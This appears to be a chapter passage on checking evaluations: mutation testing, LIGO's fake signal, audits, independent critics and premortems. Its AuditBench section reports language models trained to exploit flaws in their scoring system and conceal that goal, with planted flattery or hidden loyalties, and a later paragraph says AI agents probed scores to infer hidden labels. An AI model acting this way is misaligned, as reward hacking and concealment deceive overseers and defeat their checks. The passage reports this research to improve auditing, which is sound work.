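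### Planted faults in software

A team can use a negative control to check whether its evaluation accepts one wrong answer. If the team plants many known faults in a working system, it can also estimate what share of them the evaluation catches.

Programmers call this *mutation testing*. Suppose a shop gives a discount to customers aged 65 or over, and the program checks whether `age >= 65`. A tool changes this to `age > 65` and runs the tests again. Tests with customers aged 30 and 80 pass on both versions, so they miss the fault. The programmer sees that this fault, or *mutant*, survived and adds a test with a customer who is exactly 65.

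Google has used mutation testing since 2014. In *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?*, Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues (2021) analysed almost 15 million mutants. Programmers who saw surviving mutants wrote more tests, and their tests became better at catching later mutants.

The researchers also checked whether catching mutants helps catch real faults. For 1,502 serious bugs that programmers had already fixed, they planted mutants in the code from before the fix. For 70 per cent of the bugs, at least one mutant survived the old tests but not the tests that came with the fix. A programmer who had seen that mutant and written a test for it might well have found the bug.

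The other 30 per cent had no such mutant. In a sample of 50 of these bugs, 23 could not be imitated by any obvious small change to the code, which suggests that about 14 per cent of all the bugs were beyond the method's reach. These included mistakes in the specification, because mutation testing can show whether tests check an algorithm properly but not whether it is the right algorithm. This seriously limits its use in guarding against substitution, since a team that has solved the wrong problem can catch every mutant without discovering its mistake.

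*What It Would Take to Use Mutation Testing in Industry* (2020), a study at Facebook, also notes that standard mutants miss certain kinds of real fault. The method also takes a lot of computation. The check on the 1,502 bugs needed over 33 million runs of groups of tests, and *Practical Mutation Testing at Scale* (2021) reports that most mutants are not worth writing a test for. Google therefore plants at most one mutant per line, and only in newly changed code.

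Planted faults are also a way to check tests written by AI. In *TestSuiteBench* (2026), coding agents wrote tests from the specifications of 165 applications, and each planted fault broke one requirement. The strongest agent's tests caught just over half the faults, although the agents' own programs passed most of the reference tests.

### A fake gravitational wave

In 2010, physicists at the LIGO and Virgo observatories were searching for gravitational waves, faint ripples in space from events such as merging black holes. Nobody had detected one yet, so they had no real example to test their search on.

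LIGO's scientists agreed that a few chosen colleagues could secretly add fake signals to the data. There might be none, one or several, as LIGO explains, and the answer stayed in a sealed envelope until the searches were complete. In September 2010 the detectors picked up a strong signal, which the scientists nicknamed the Big Dog. They alerted astronomers, who pointed telescopes at the sky, and they wrote a paper. LIGO's managers revealed on 14 March 2011 that the signal was fake, according to Laser Focus World's *False alarm raises integrity of LIGO report*.

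The search for merging stars and black holes had worked. Noise would produce such a strong candidate less than once in 7,000 years, according to slides from GWPAW (2012), a workshop on gravitational waves. In a more general search for short bursts, noise would produce such a signal about once in 3.3 years, according to Hayama (2011), too often to meet that search's detection threshold of once in 8 years. The exercise therefore also let the scientists compare two methods on the same event.

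It also tested their judgement, because the envelope gave people on both sides a reason to doubt themselves. In a talk from LIGO (2017), the speaker recalls being torn between staying up all night for a possible Nobel Prize and dismissing the signal as a fake.

The test required the team to work for months on a signal that might be fake. A participant writes in Nautilus' *The Cosmologists Who Faked It* that the team had never worked harder, and swung daily between exhilaration and exhaustion. LIGO acknowledges that any member could have looked for traces of the fake, so the secrecy depended on trust. Hayama also reports that the colleagues who created the fake used old code, which mistakenly reversed the sign of one of the data streams.

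### Language models with a hidden goal

In 2025, researchers played a similar game with a language model. They trained it to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers and to conceal this objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

This result is encouraging, but it covers only one planted objective in one model, and the teams can't repeat the test once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery or a secret preference for Russia's interests, and used an AI agent as the investigator. The agent could make ten guesses about each model. At least one guess was right in 35.5 per cent of runs when the agent used only ordinary conversation, and in 58.0 per cent when it also had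 the best extra tool.

The agent's success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3 per cent of runs on the easiest type of model and 22.2 per cent on the hardest. Tools that helped with the easy models often made results worse on the hard ones, so a developer who had tested a tool only on the easy type would have trusted it too much.

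Faults that arise naturally may be even harder to find. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow retraining can leave traces that would be missing if a behaviour had emerged more gradually. All 56 models also had something to find, so the success rate doesn't measure how often the agent would wrongly flag a harmless model. LIGO's scientists avoided this problem by leaving open the possibility that no fake signal had been injected.

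### What a clean result is worth

The share of planted faults that an evaluation catches helps a team to interpret a pass. Suppose that 30 per cent of methods have a serious fault, that methods without one always pass, and that the evaluation catches a share d of the faults. After a pass, the chance that a method still has a fault is

0.3 × (1 − d) / (0.3 × (1 − d) + 0.7)

| Share of faults caught | Chance of a fault after a pass |
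|---|---|
| 20% | 26% |
| 50% | 18% |
| 70% | 11% |
| 95% | 2% |

If an evaluation catches only a fifth of faults, a pass lowers the chance of a fault from 30 per cent to about 26. The calculation assumes that real faults are as easy to find as planted ones. If they are only half as easy to find, an evaluation that catches 70 per cent of planted faults will catch 35 per cent of real ones, and the chance of a fault after a pass will be 22 per cent instead of 11.

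### Audit a random sample

If a trusted criterion measure, such as careful review by an expert, is impractical to use on every case, a team can still apply it to a random sample of the passing results.

Suppose that a system makes 1,000 attempts at a task and 800 pass an automatic test. Experts examine 60 of the passes, chosen at random, and judge 33 of them sound. The share of sound passes is 33/60, or 0.55, so the estimated true success rate is

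0.80 × 0.55 = 0.44

The standard error of the 0.55 is √(0.55 × 0.45 / 60), or about 0.064, so a 95 per cent interval for the share of sound passes is about 0.42 to 0.68. Multiplying by 0.80 gives an interval of roughly 34 to 54 per cent for the true success rate. The audit shows that 80 per cent is much too high, but it can't distinguish a true rate of 40 per cent from one of 50 per cent.

This calculation assumes that no failing attempt was sound. To check, the experts could also examine 20 of the 200 failures. If two of those 20 were sound, the estimate would rise by 0.20 × 0.10, or 2 percentage points, to 46 per cent.

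Experts make mistakes too, so the team should mix in some work it already knows is sound, as METR did with the human patches. If the experts accept only 90 per cent of that work, and never accept unsound work, the original estimate of 44 per cent rises to 0.44 / 0.9, or 49 per cent.

At half an hour each, the 60 reviews take 30 hours. Halving the width of the interval requires four times as many reviews, or 120 hours. Testing takes far longer when the criterion measure is slow, as it was when doctors had to count deaths to judge the heart-rhythm drugs.

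The sample has to be random. If the experts examine only suspicious passes, they will find many faults, but the share of faulty passes won't apply to the rest.

An audit can also go out of date. Suppose the team improves its system and 900 attempts now pass. If the team assumes that 55 per cent of passes are still sound, it will report a true rate of about 50 per cent. But if all the extra passes come from exploiting a flaw in the test, the true rate is still 44 per cent. The team would have to repeat the audit to find the true rate.

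### Let someone else design the harder test

A team's own checks cover only the failures it has thought of, and it has reasons to overlook others. An independent critic can help by designing a harder test within the scope of the team's claim. The team first finalizes its method and claim and gives the critic full access to both. It may not change the method before the test.

Researchers have published many defences meant to stop small, deliberate changes to a picture from fooling an image classifier. These defences have often failed when other researchers designed an attack for the specific defence.

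Yu and colleagues' new tests for SWE-bench Verified suggest how much an outside check can change an evaluation's results. They ran the tests on 11,041 patches from the 30 leading agents, all of which had passed the original tests. Of these, 2,184 (19.8 per cent) failed. The top agent's score fell from 78.8 to 62.2 per cent, and it dropped to fifth place. Nobody could have tuned those agents to the new tests, which did not yet exist. But Yu and colleagues worked from each problem's reference solution rather than targeting any one agent, so a critic who studied one agent closely might find more failures.

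A critic rewarded for breaking things may design an unfair test. Showing that a good solution can pass helps guard against this. Yu and colleagues required the reference solution to pass, and they loosened tests that had rejected patches they judged equivalent to it. Language models made many of these judgements, so some of the 2,184 rejected patches may still be correct.

If the critic finds nothing, how much the result means depends on the critic's skill. A team can measure that skill by planting faults for the critic to find, as in the auditing games. Good critics are also expensive because the work may take an expert weeks, but a rival research group may be willing to do it for free.

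### Start with the part most likely to fail

A team can also avoid a long run of uninformative passes by working on the hardest part first. Astro Teller, who runs X, a research lab owned by Google's parent company, imagines a project to make a monkey recite Shakespeare while standing on a pedestal. Building the pedestal is easy and gives the team something to show the boss, but the pedestal is useless if nobody can train the monkey, so Teller advises starting with the monkey.

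Suppose that each part costs 10 units, that training the monkey has a 20 per cent chance of success and building the pedestal has a 95 per cent chance. The team stops as soon as one part fails. The expected cost is then

- monkey first: 10 + 0.20 × 10 = 12
- pedestal first: 10 + 0.95 × 10 = 19.5

The chance of completing the project is 19 per cent either way, but the first order wastes much less on projects that fail. The cheapest order starts with the part that has the highest chance of failure per unit of cost. If training the monkey cost 100 units and the pedestal only 2, building the pedestal first would be slightly cheaper, but the finished pedestal would still give no evidence about whether the monkey can learn.

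The evidence that the rule helps real projects is mostly anecdotal. X, the lab that promotes the rule, chose Foghorn as an example. The Foghorn team could make fuel from seawater, but it stopped when it saw no way to reach a competitive price soon enough.

Foghorn also illustrates why a team should decide in advance what result would end the project. After a disappointing result, people who have spent years on a method can usually find a reason to continue. A stopping rule can be too strict, though. In the earlier example, a team that stopped after a single failure on the severe test would abandon one in five methods that solve the target problem. If it stopped only after a method failed two independent tests of this kind, it would abandon 4 per cent of these good methods and still reject 81 per cent of those that solve only the proxy.

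Gary Klein, a psychologist who studies decisions, proposed the *premortem* to find weak points in a plan. Before the project starts, its leader tells the team to imagine that it has failed completely. Everyone spends a few minutes writing down reasons for the failure, then they take turns reading them aloud. The exercise takes about an hour and lets people voice doubts without seeming disloyal.

Klein has written that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30 per cent better at identifying the reasons for it. This claim goes back to a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington, which measured the number and kind of reasons people gave, not whether the reasons were right. Klein and two colleagues published a more direct test in 2010, in which people assessed a plan for dealing with a flu epidemic. Those who did a premortem lost more confidence in the plan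 than those who used other methods, such as listing its pros and cons. Lower confidence is useful if people were overconfident, but the experiment did not show that premortems make projects more successful.

A premortem also can't reveal a problem that nobody on the team can imagine. Sometimes the hardest part of a problem can't be studied yet, as when researchers want to align systems that don't exist. They can still start with the hardest version that would give them an answer.

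### When the harder test becomes the next proxy

A harder test is still a proxy unless it is the target problem itself, and Goodhart's law applies to it too once people optimise for it. Bean and colleagues note that this can happen even if everyone acts in good faith. Models did markedly worse on a new set of questions similar to GSM8K's, probably because they had seen some of the originals or close copies in training.

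Freiesleben and Zezulka explain that a score is a good estimate of performance on new cases only if the test data are independent of the models. Each time researchers use test results to improve a model, they weaken that independence and need a larger test set to get an equally reliable estimate.

One remedy is for a team to keep some test items secret and score them itself. The scores still leak information, though, and AI agents have used them to work out hidden labels by changing one answer at a time. Secret items are also hard for outsiders to check, and outsiders found many of the faults in public coding benchmarks.

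The other remedy is to write new items for each round. This costs money each time, and scores from different rounds are comparable only if some of the same systems are tested in both. New items can also repeat the old faults, as happened when language models replaced crowd-workers in writing sentence pairs.

Teams can slow the process by using their best tests rarely. They might run an automatic test thousands of times, audit a few dozen results and attempt the full target problem once. In the example of the hundred methods, the winner scored 3.5 on average, although its true value was 1.8. If the team retests only that method, with new, independent errors, it will score 1.8 on average. But if the team retests ten finalists and reports the best new score, that figure will be too high again.
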